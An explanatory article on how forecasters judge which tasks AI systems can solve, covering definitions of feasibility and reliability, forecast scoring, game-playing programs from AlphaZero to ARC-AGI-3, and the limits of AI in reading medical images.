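# Which tasks AI systems can be expected to solve, and how forecasters judge it

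## Background: what counts as a task, and what counts as solving it

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern AI as a whole, such as when machines will match people at everything, while others concern single tasks. A task is a piece of work with a stated input, a stated output and a standard for judging the output. Forecasts about single tasks are easier to check, and they are usually closer to what a hospital, a court or an investor needs to know.

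A forecaster asking whether an AI system can do a task as well as a skilled person has reason to expect a different answer for each of these four tasks: winning at the board game Go, spotting a tumour on a scan, predicting which tenants will face eviction next year, and deciding whether a firm should enter a new market.

Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play against itself as many times as the budget allows. The game program serves as a simulator, which computes the result of each action so that a system can practise without acting in the world. The final position determines the winner. Nobody has a comparable simulator for tumours, but hospitals hold large archives of scans with a later diagnosis on file, and much of what a radiologist needs is in the image. A system trained on these scans may still perform worse when it is used with a different scanner or a different group of patients.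 Researchers call this difference between the training cases and the cases in use distribution shift.

Eviction records are plentiful too, and anyone can look up the answer a year later. Yet an eviction may follow from a lost job or an illness that happens after the prediction, so even the best possible predictor would make some errors with the information available. Statisticians call this irreducible error. Market entry is harder still, because comparable past cases are few, rivals react to the decision, and nobody observes what would have happened if the firm had stayed out. The directors may not even agree on an objective function, a rule that turns an outcome into a number to maximise or minimise. Some may care about profit in two years and others about market share in ten.

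### Four meanings of "AI can do it"

The weakest claim is that a machine could do the task in principle. Shapiro, in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, frames the general version as the question of whether intelligence is a computable function. A yes would not establish when a machine will do the task, which might be in five years or five hundred.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. Respondents were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This keeps business strategy out of the forecast, but a task can be feasible while no system for it exists, so nobody can be sure when it has become feasible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine learning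 researchers, used the wording "achieved and made public". Outsiders can check whether this has happened, but it depends on what laboratories decide to build and publish. The two surveys' dates for the same milestone therefore refer to different events.

Being reliable enough to use is yet another standard, and it varies with the use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps by operating software tools. It points out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own. If failures are independent, such an agent has only about a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

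Rabanser and colleagues separate average success from four other properties: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or environment, predictability of failures, and limited damage from failures. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, but the result is a reason not to treat a rising success rate as evidence that people can leave a system unattended.

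The last meaning is actual use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method from developing products, deciding to adopt them, and the wider spread of their use. The amount of use also varies. The essay cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, and that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

A forecast that AI will solve a task can be right in one sense of "solve" and wrong in another. Suppose a forecaster had predicted that software would soon be able to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The forecast would have looked right on feasibility, because a warning tool from the company Epic seemed highly accurate in internal validation. It would have been right on actual use, because hospitals installed the tool. But it would have been wrong on reliability, because in hospitals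 the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts. One of the tool's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the validation data had contained part of the answer.

Experts may also confuse these meanings. Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116. One of several possible explanations is that some respondents considered adoption when answering the question about occupations, although it included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

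A related problem with benchmarks is construct validity, which is psychologists' and test designers' term for the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam. A forecaster who had predicted that result would have been right about the exam but learned little about legal practice, because the exam gives more weight to knowledge of the subject than to the skills of a working lawyer. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues more broadly that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Go is one clear exception, since it is very easy to score and the score captures the whole task, but the concern applies much more strongly to market entry.

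### How the systems learn

In supervised learning, developers give a program many examples with the right answer attached, such as scans with their diagnoses. The program starts with arbitrary internal settings and produces a guess for each example. An objective function expresses the error as a number, and the training procedure adjusts the settings slightly to reduce that number. After many rounds, the developers test the program on examples they held back. A good test result carries over to new cases only if they resemble the old ones. The program is also limited to the information in its input. If a radiologist needs the patient's history to interpret a shadow on a scan, a program that receives only the scan is missing that information.

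Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it right answers to copy. The system tries actions and receives a reward, a number for how well things went, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. This usually takes very many attempts, many of them bad, so it suits tasks in which a bad attempt does little harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed a few hours of play against itself. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the comparable cycle of practice and improvement for self-driving cars took over two decades, because safety limited how fast developers could extend each round of driving. Where no simulator exists, the reward can sometimes come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right or how good it is. For computer code, automatic tests can serve as the verifier, at least for the behaviour they cover.

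A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. The right answer is whatever comes next in the text, so nobody has to label it. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies and through reinforcement learning, with rewards from human ratings or verifiers. The main consequence for forecasters is that one model can attempt thousands of tasks for which nobody assembled a dataset. Before language models, forecasters could sensibly start by asking whether labelled examples of a task existed. Now they also have to guess how much of the skill is already present in written text, which is much harder to look up.

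### Computational complexity and "AI-complete" tasks

In discussions of AI forecasting, a task is tractable if existing or foreseeable AI methods will probably solve it. Complexity theorists instead call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance correctly in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

A task can be hard in one sense and easy in the other. In chess, Shapiro's example, searching every possible continuation would establish the true value of any position, but this is infeasible for most positions. Chess programs instead use an evaluation function to estimate how good a position is, and these estimates are useful even though nobody has proved them correct. With evictions the situation is reversed. A computer can print a yes or a no for each tenant in almost no time, but accurate answers depend on missing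 information that no amount of computing can supply. Complexity theory can't be applied to market entry until someone defines a correct answer. Shapiro notes that natural language presents the same difficulty, since nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, and so there can be none for a program.

A task is AI-complete if solving it amounts to producing a generally intelligent program. Researchers coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, where an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for all. Shapiro counts natural language, vision, learning, robotics, and knowledge representation and reasoning as AI-complete. He argues that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system.

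Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to define AI-completeness precisely. He posits a "Human Oracle", a function that can compute whatever any human mind can compute. A problem is AI-complete if the Oracle can solve it and every other problem the Oracle can solve can be converted into it in polynomial time. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, meets both conditions because an examiner can turn any problem into a question. Chess does not, because a starting position can encode only limited information. Yampolskiy classes programming as AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem but not necessarily solvable by people. His example of a programming task that people might be unable to do is writing a program that passes the Turing test.

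The term "AI-complete" is a poor guide to when AI will solve a task, because it applies to the full version of a problem, while forecasters mostly consider restricted versions. Spotting a tumour, for example, is a vision task, but it does not require a system to interpret everything a camera might show. Yampolskiy's list of probable AI-complete problems includes machine translation. Large language models now translate well enough for much everyday use, but this has not settled whether they are generally intelligent.

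### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters commonly state a probability, and the Brier score measures how far those probabilities were from what happened. Each forecast's error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

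Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each forecast the same ten AI milestones, and six of the ten happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% for all ten (six happen) | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 | 0.24 |
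| Ben | 80% for five (four happen), 40% for five (two happen) | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Carla | 100% for Ben's first five, 0% for the other five | 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.00 | 0.30 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Ben has the better score because he also separates the likelier milestones from the less likely ones, a skill researchers call discrimination. Carla sorts the milestones exactly as Ben does, but she is so overconfident that her score is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time. Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

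The same measures apply to an AI system's confidence in its own answers. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and reported 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination had generally improved on only one of the two benchmarks. A model's average confidence could therefore be about right while its ratings were still a poor guide to which answers to check.

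Brier scores for AI milestones need careful interpretation, partly because samples are small. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of five independent events an 80% chance, exactly four will happen only about 41% of the time. Milestones are often not independent either, since one new method can bring several of them forward together. A forecaster can also score above zero without making a mistake. If each tenant in a group has a 20% chance of eviction and nothing available distinguishes one tenant from another, the best expected score is 0.16.

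### Candidate criteria

Researchers and forecasters have proposed many criteria for predicting which tasks AI will solve first. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, for example, have 21 for judging whether a task suits machine learning, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The eight below cover the main ideas, and the cases that follow test them. The criteria overlap, and they can give opposite answers for the same task. Predicting evictions, for instance, offers many examples and a checkable answer, but also has a high irreducible error.

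| Criterion | Why AI should solve such tasks sooner |
|---|---|
| Clear objective and simulator | The system can practise cheaply, with a score for every attempt. |
| Many examples and little context | Past cases show the right answers, and the input contains what a person would need. |
| Checkable answers | A verifier can reject wrong answers, both in training and in use. |
| Short duration | Fewer steps leave fewer chances for an error to spoil the result. |
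| Low irreducible error | The information available largely determines the outcome. |
| Stable conditions | The cases in use resemble the cases in training. |
| Routine steps | People can write the procedure down as explicit rules. |
| Match between a task's demands and a system's abilities | The task calls for abilities that current systems already have. |

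## Board games, card games and negotiation games

Games have clearer objectives than most tasks and take less compute to simulate. In his Nobel Prize in Chemistry lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Demis Hassabis (2024), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, listed three properties of a problem that suits AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

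A combinatorial search space is the set of possible solutions to a problem made up of many choices. Its size multiplies with every choice, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. A large space counts in AI's favour because learning is useful there, even though the space is harder to search. In a small space, such as that of noughts and crosses, an ordinary program can check every possibility without learning anything. In a very large one, a program needs a way to pick out the few options worth examining. Whether it can learn to do so depends on the objective function and the data or simulator.

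### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows what each property contributes. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games to study. It improved by repeating a loop:

1. **Self-play.** The program plays complete games against itself. The rules of the game serve as the simulator. For chess it played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second, on 5,000 specialised chips.
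2. **Policy and value network.** For each position, a neural network produces a probability for every move (the policy) and an estimate of the final result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win (the value).
3. **Tree search.** Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that lead to positions with high values, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The share of simulations that pass through each move becomes a new set of move probabilities, usually better than the network's own.
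4. **Retraining.** The training procedure adjusts the network so that its values move towards the actual results and its move probabilities move towards those from the search. The updated network then plays the next games.

Retraining reduces a quantity called the loss. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's internal settings small, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the game's result, v is the network's value, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the search's probability for the same move. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but 480 of the 800 simulations go through it. Then π is 60%, and retraining raises the network's 10% towards that figure. If the network valued the position at +0.3 and the player went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69, and retraining lowers the value.

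The training loop works because the network plays better with search than without it, so it always has a stronger player to imitate. The results of finished games correct the network's evaluations, since a network that overrates its positions keeps losing games it predicted it would win.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games against leading programs.

| Game | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses | Training time needed to overtake an earlier program |
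|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60, 0, 40 | 8 hours (the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol) |

In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine. The size of the search space was a poor guide to difficulty. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, puts the number of possible positions at 10⁷¹ for shogi and 10⁴⁷ for chess, yet AlphaZero overtook Elmo, the best shogi program, sooner than it overtook Stockfish, perhaps partly because Elmo was the weaker program.

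### Early forecasts for chess, Go and poker

Hassabis's properties do not tell a forecaster when AI will solve a problem. Chess already had a clear objective and exact rules in November 1957, when Herbert Simon read out a paper he had written with Allen Newell. In that paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. They had also distinguished, much as Hassabis does, between well-structured problems and problems whose goal is vague or whose solution method nobody knows. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the prediction, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that it relied on vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1957.

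For Go, many forecasters erred in the other direction, expecting progress to take longer than it did. In a 1997 interview that Deccan Herald reprinted, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans. Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat a professional 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1.

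Pessimists about Go had good reasons, because chess programs relied on fast search and a hand-written evaluation function, and nobody had managed to write a good one for Go. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s, called brute-force search worthless for the game. He was right about the method, but researchers later found a way for a network to learn the evaluation. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, forecast that a machine would win at Go within about ten years. His date was almost exact, although he expected the machine to win by brute force. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take another ten years, but it took two.

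Poker followed the same pattern. In early 2016, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* predicted that computers would struggle for a while to win at ten-player no-limit poker. Three years later, a program beat professionals at the six-player game.

These games are weak evidence for Hassabis's rule because he stated it after the results were known. Still, a forecaster who applied the rule in 1997 would have classified Go as a good problem for AI, at a time when many experts thought it was nearly hopeless.

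### Hidden information

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so the value of a bet depends partly on how the player would have acted with other cards. If she raises only with strong hands, her opponents will fold whenever she raises, and her strong hands will earn little. She has to bluff with some weak hands, often enough that opponents will call some of her raises but not so often that she loses money by it.

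Researchers therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Simple self-play may never reach one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus first played against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it estimated how much each alternative action would have earned and made the more profitable actions more likely in future. This method, counterfactual regret minimisation, produced a rough strategy for the whole game for about $150 of cloud computing.

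During play, Pluribus improved on the rough strategy by searching a few moves ahead. The search has to estimate what happens after it stops, and any single estimate is unreliable when opponents can change how they play. Brown and Sandholm's new technique let every player in the search choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, which favours strategies that work against all four.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at the game, facing five of them at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The standard error was 25 thousandths, even after a correction for luck, so the result is less than two standard errors above zero. Theory adds little support, because with more than two players an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will avoid losing.

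Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at more than 10³³, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The methods that succeeded in poker need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, so they are not feasible for Stratego.

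DeepMind's program DeepNash avoided the problem by not using search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by self-play with a penalty for departing from a reference strategy. The penalty keeps the learning from cycling between strategies, so it settles on one, which becomes the reference for the next round. The paper illustrates this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both players start by choosing heads 99.9% of the time. After one round, one chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%, and further rounds bring both closer to the equilibrium of 50%.

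DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and reached third place in its rankings. It played at expert level, but the best people were still better. Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which returned to using search. They trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. The training data were easy to get because the program has access to the true arrangement of the pieces in self-play. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements, plays out its options under each, and adjusts its strategy accordingly.

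In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could study its play between games over three weeks, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial efforts used millions of dollars' worth of computing. A simulator that computed millions of moves a second helped keep the cost down.

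A fast simulator was also central to a result in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by fairly plain self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Its simulator produced over 40 million frames a second on a single processor. Games with hidden information required new methods, but they still required an accurate simulator. Sokota and colleagues limit their claims to problems for which someone can build one.

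### Negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Promises are not binding. A program can simulate the board exactly, but it has no comparable model of how people respond to an offer or a betrayal. If it trains only against itself, it may develop habits that work with its copies but that human allies don't understand.

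Meta's program Cicero, described in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022), therefore learned from people as well. Meta's researchers trained its language model on messages from about 40,000 online games. On each turn, Cicero predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation. It then looks for better moves, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. DeepNash used a similar penalty, but for straying from its own earlier strategy. Cicero then writes messages that fit its chosen plan, and filters remove those that make no sense or would harm its position.

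Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The league used short negotiation periods, and not all of its players were experts, so this result is weaker evidence than Niemeijer's defeat.

A high score also does not show that Cicero negotiates well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) found that in about two dozen further games against people, Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents through strategy but was weak at persuasion and deception. A forecaster who had predicted that AI would win at Diplomacy would have been right about the result, but perhaps not about AI's ability to negotiate, the skill that made the game interesting.

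### Superhuman programs that lose

A program can beat every champion and still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a very strong Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and threatening the ring in a way KataGo didn't recognise until too late. The attacker was otherwise a poor player. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat strong Go programs.

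*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the weakness, including training on examples of the attack. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Self-play can also fail without an attacker. In the children's game Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and in the usual version whoever takes the last match wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. With heaps of 1, 2 and 3, the player to move therefore loses, but adding one match to the largest heap makes the position a win.

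*Impartial Games* (2022), by Bei Zhou and Søren Riis, found that programs in the style of AlphaZero struggle to learn Nim as the board grows. Networks learn most easily when similar positions have similar values, but in Nim removing a single match can reverse the result. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) adds that on larger boards the networks' predictions were close to random. A few lines of ordinary code can play Nim perfectly. But Nim has an exact simulator, a clear objective and, with enough heaps, a huge number of positions, so it is a counterexample to the idea that Hassabis's properties are enough for self-play to succeed.

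"Solved" can therefore mean at least three things for a game. Mathematicians have solved Nim in the sense that they know the right move in every position. Go programs have solved Go in the sense that they beat the best people in normal play, which is what the forecasters of 1997 had in mind. The third meaning is that a program is safe against an opponent who searches for its mistakes, and Go programs have not achieved this. This third meaning matters most outside games, wherever someone stands to gain from making a system fail.

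### Games with unknown rules

AlphaZero is given the rules of a game, but a system tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has to work them out. The benchmark consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the system must also discover the goal and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

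The score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the system needed, with the result squared and capped at 1. The person is the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes ten times as many actions gets 1% for the level. One that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the person would score about 63%, so the score is not the percentage of games solved.

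Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's release, 0.37%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extrapolated the trend to predict that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

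Astra also scored 99.9% with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, so the model does not have to reconstruct its earlier thinking. The Standard score is better for comparing models, while the higher score may be closer to what a customer using those features would get. The news site EconoTimes still reported both scores in late October 2026.

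The harness had already caused a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with the two settings and 7.8% in the official test. The first score is nearly five times the second, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two tests may have differed in other ways too. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all users, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. Forecasters who ask when a model will reach a given score also need to name the harness.

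ARC Prize observed that Astra turned what it saw of unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to plan. These rules served as a rough simulator, which suggests that a system does not always need to be given one, at least for small games that respond immediately to every action.

It is less certain how new the games were to the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results do not show that Anthropic trained for the test, but developers can produce large numbers of puzzle games to train on even when the test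 games are secret.

### Protein structures

Hassabis's main example outside games is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms from the sequence of amino acids. A typical protein could take an estimated 10³⁰⁰ shapes, so checking them all is impossible.

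The objective was clear because researchers could measure how far a predicted protein structure was from the one found by experiment. CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, tested predictions independently. Predictions needed an average error below one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, to be useful to experimenters. The best results had barely improved for a decade before the first AlphaFold entered in 2018. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy in 2020, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

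AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades, some of which had each taken years of work, rather than from any counterpart to self-play. Its network produced a structure and refined it several times instead of searching a tree of moves, and its design included some knowledge of evolution and physics. This supports the part of Hassabis's rule under which data can replace a simulator. It also shows that "a lot of data" may depend on decades of other people's work, which a forecaster can check by looking at how fast the relevant archive is growing.

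Hassabis makes the much broader conjecture that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary rather than a quantum computer, can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. AlphaFold is one encouraging example, but it is far from establishing this for every natural pattern.

He also hopes that AI will shorten drug discovery from years to months. By his rule, AI should speed up the search for candidate molecules well before it speeds up clinical trials. Chemists can define what it means for a molecule to bind to a protein, and they have data on many that do. Whether a drug helps patients without harming them is also a fairly clear question, but no accurate simulator of a patient exists, and the data come from slow and expensive trials.

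## Reading medical images

Like AlphaFold, programs that read medical images learn from solved examples. The usual rule is that a neural network can learn a classification if people can make it from a small input with little outside context and enough labelled examples exist. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls such tasks perception, to distinguish them from judgement and prediction. Radiology seemed to fit the rule so well that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists.

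### Rules of thumb for classification

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Andrew Ng (2016) told business executives, as a rule of thumb, that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. His examples included checking security video for suspicious behaviour and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Automating a task requires data, and Ng estimated that a photo-tagging program needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. He also warned that one-second tasks are often part of a larger process.

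The time limit roughly excludes tasks that need a lot of context, since someone who answers that fast has no time to look anything up or reason through many steps. It does not exclude tasks that need expertise. An experienced radiologist may recognise at a glance a fracture that a typical person would never notice. The rule also does not account for irreducible error due to chance. A loan officer can guess in a second whether a stranger will repay a loan, but neither the officer nor a network can remove that error.

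*When to Assume Neural Networks Can Solve a Problem* (2020), a blog post from the software company MindsDB, states these assumptions more explicitly. It gives four conditions under which a neural network can probably solve a problem.

| Condition | Stated confidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Another machine learning method already solves the problem | Almost certain | A much larger general-purpose network can learn whatever the other method uses |
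| Machine learning already solves a very similar problem | Very high | The differences between the two sets of data matter little |
| People can solve it from a small input with little context | High | The input contains most of what a person would use |
| The input determines the answer, whether or not people can work it out | Reasonable | The input is small and includes all the relevant context |

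Whether a task is small depends on the size of the network, the size of the input and the number of possible answers. The post's example is a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 values, that shows one of two objects. In practice, the post counts a task as small if researchers have solved others at least as large on a single graphics processor, with more than one network design. To illustrate how much context a task needs, it contrasts a printing machine, whose output an engineer could estimate from temperature and humidity, with the stock market, where an investor would want to know about a company's products, managers and earnings. Its example of a deterministic problem is protein folding. The post presents all this as practical experience rather than scientific evidence.

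By these standards, tasks in radiology vary widely in difficulty. Deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia involves one image and two possible answers. According to the radiology blogger ameyarad in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, a CT scan of the abdomen can contain thousands of images, each showing at least 50 structures that can go wrong in many ways. At 512 by 512 pixels, a common size, a thousand images hold about 262 million values. The task is also open-ended, because the radiologist has to report whatever is wrong.

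### Training and testing on scans

To build a pneumonia detector, developers collect old X-rays, label each one, and train a network on them. The labels usually come from agreement between two or three experts or from a laboratory result. The trained network gives each scan a number between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold above which a scan counts as positive.

Two figures describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Neither figure is informative alone, since a program that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

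Sensitivity and specificity that are good in testing may drop after a distribution shift. Suppose hospital A X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. Of 1,000 scans, 200 come from the portable machine, and 120 of these show pneumonia. The other 800 come from a fixed machine, and 40 of these show pneumonia. A network could learn to recognise the portable machine, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the image, without learning what pneumonia looks like. If it flagged every portable scan, it would catch 120 of the 160 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 75%, and clear 760 of the 840 other patients, a specificity of 90%. Testing the network on held-back scans from hospital A would not reveal the problem, because they contain the same shortcut.

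Hospital B uses its portable machine for all kinds of patients, and 10% of scans from either machine show pneumonia. If it also takes 200 of its 1,000 scans with the portable machine, the network detects only 20 of the 100 pneumonia cases. The network's sensitivity falls from 75% to 20%, although the disease looks the same in both hospitals.

Real differences between hospitals are usually less extreme. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, partly because hospitals use slightly different equipment and record data differently. Of the models approved in the US in 2024 that reported how many sites they were tested at, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave out blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses, so the test cases are easier than those a radiologist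 sees. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they create bright streaks in the image.

A program's usefulness also depends on how doctors respond to it, which only a trial in ordinary practice can measure. US regulators approved an early generation of software for detecting breast cancer in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it than without it. In a later study of 430,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa also describes, specialists using such software found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without it found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

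### What Hinton forecast

The forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* lightly paraphrases Hinton's prediction. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years, because it could get much more experience, but then added that it might take ten. Many later accounts, including Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), mention only the five years. A commenter in the thread used ten years and set the deadline at November 2026.

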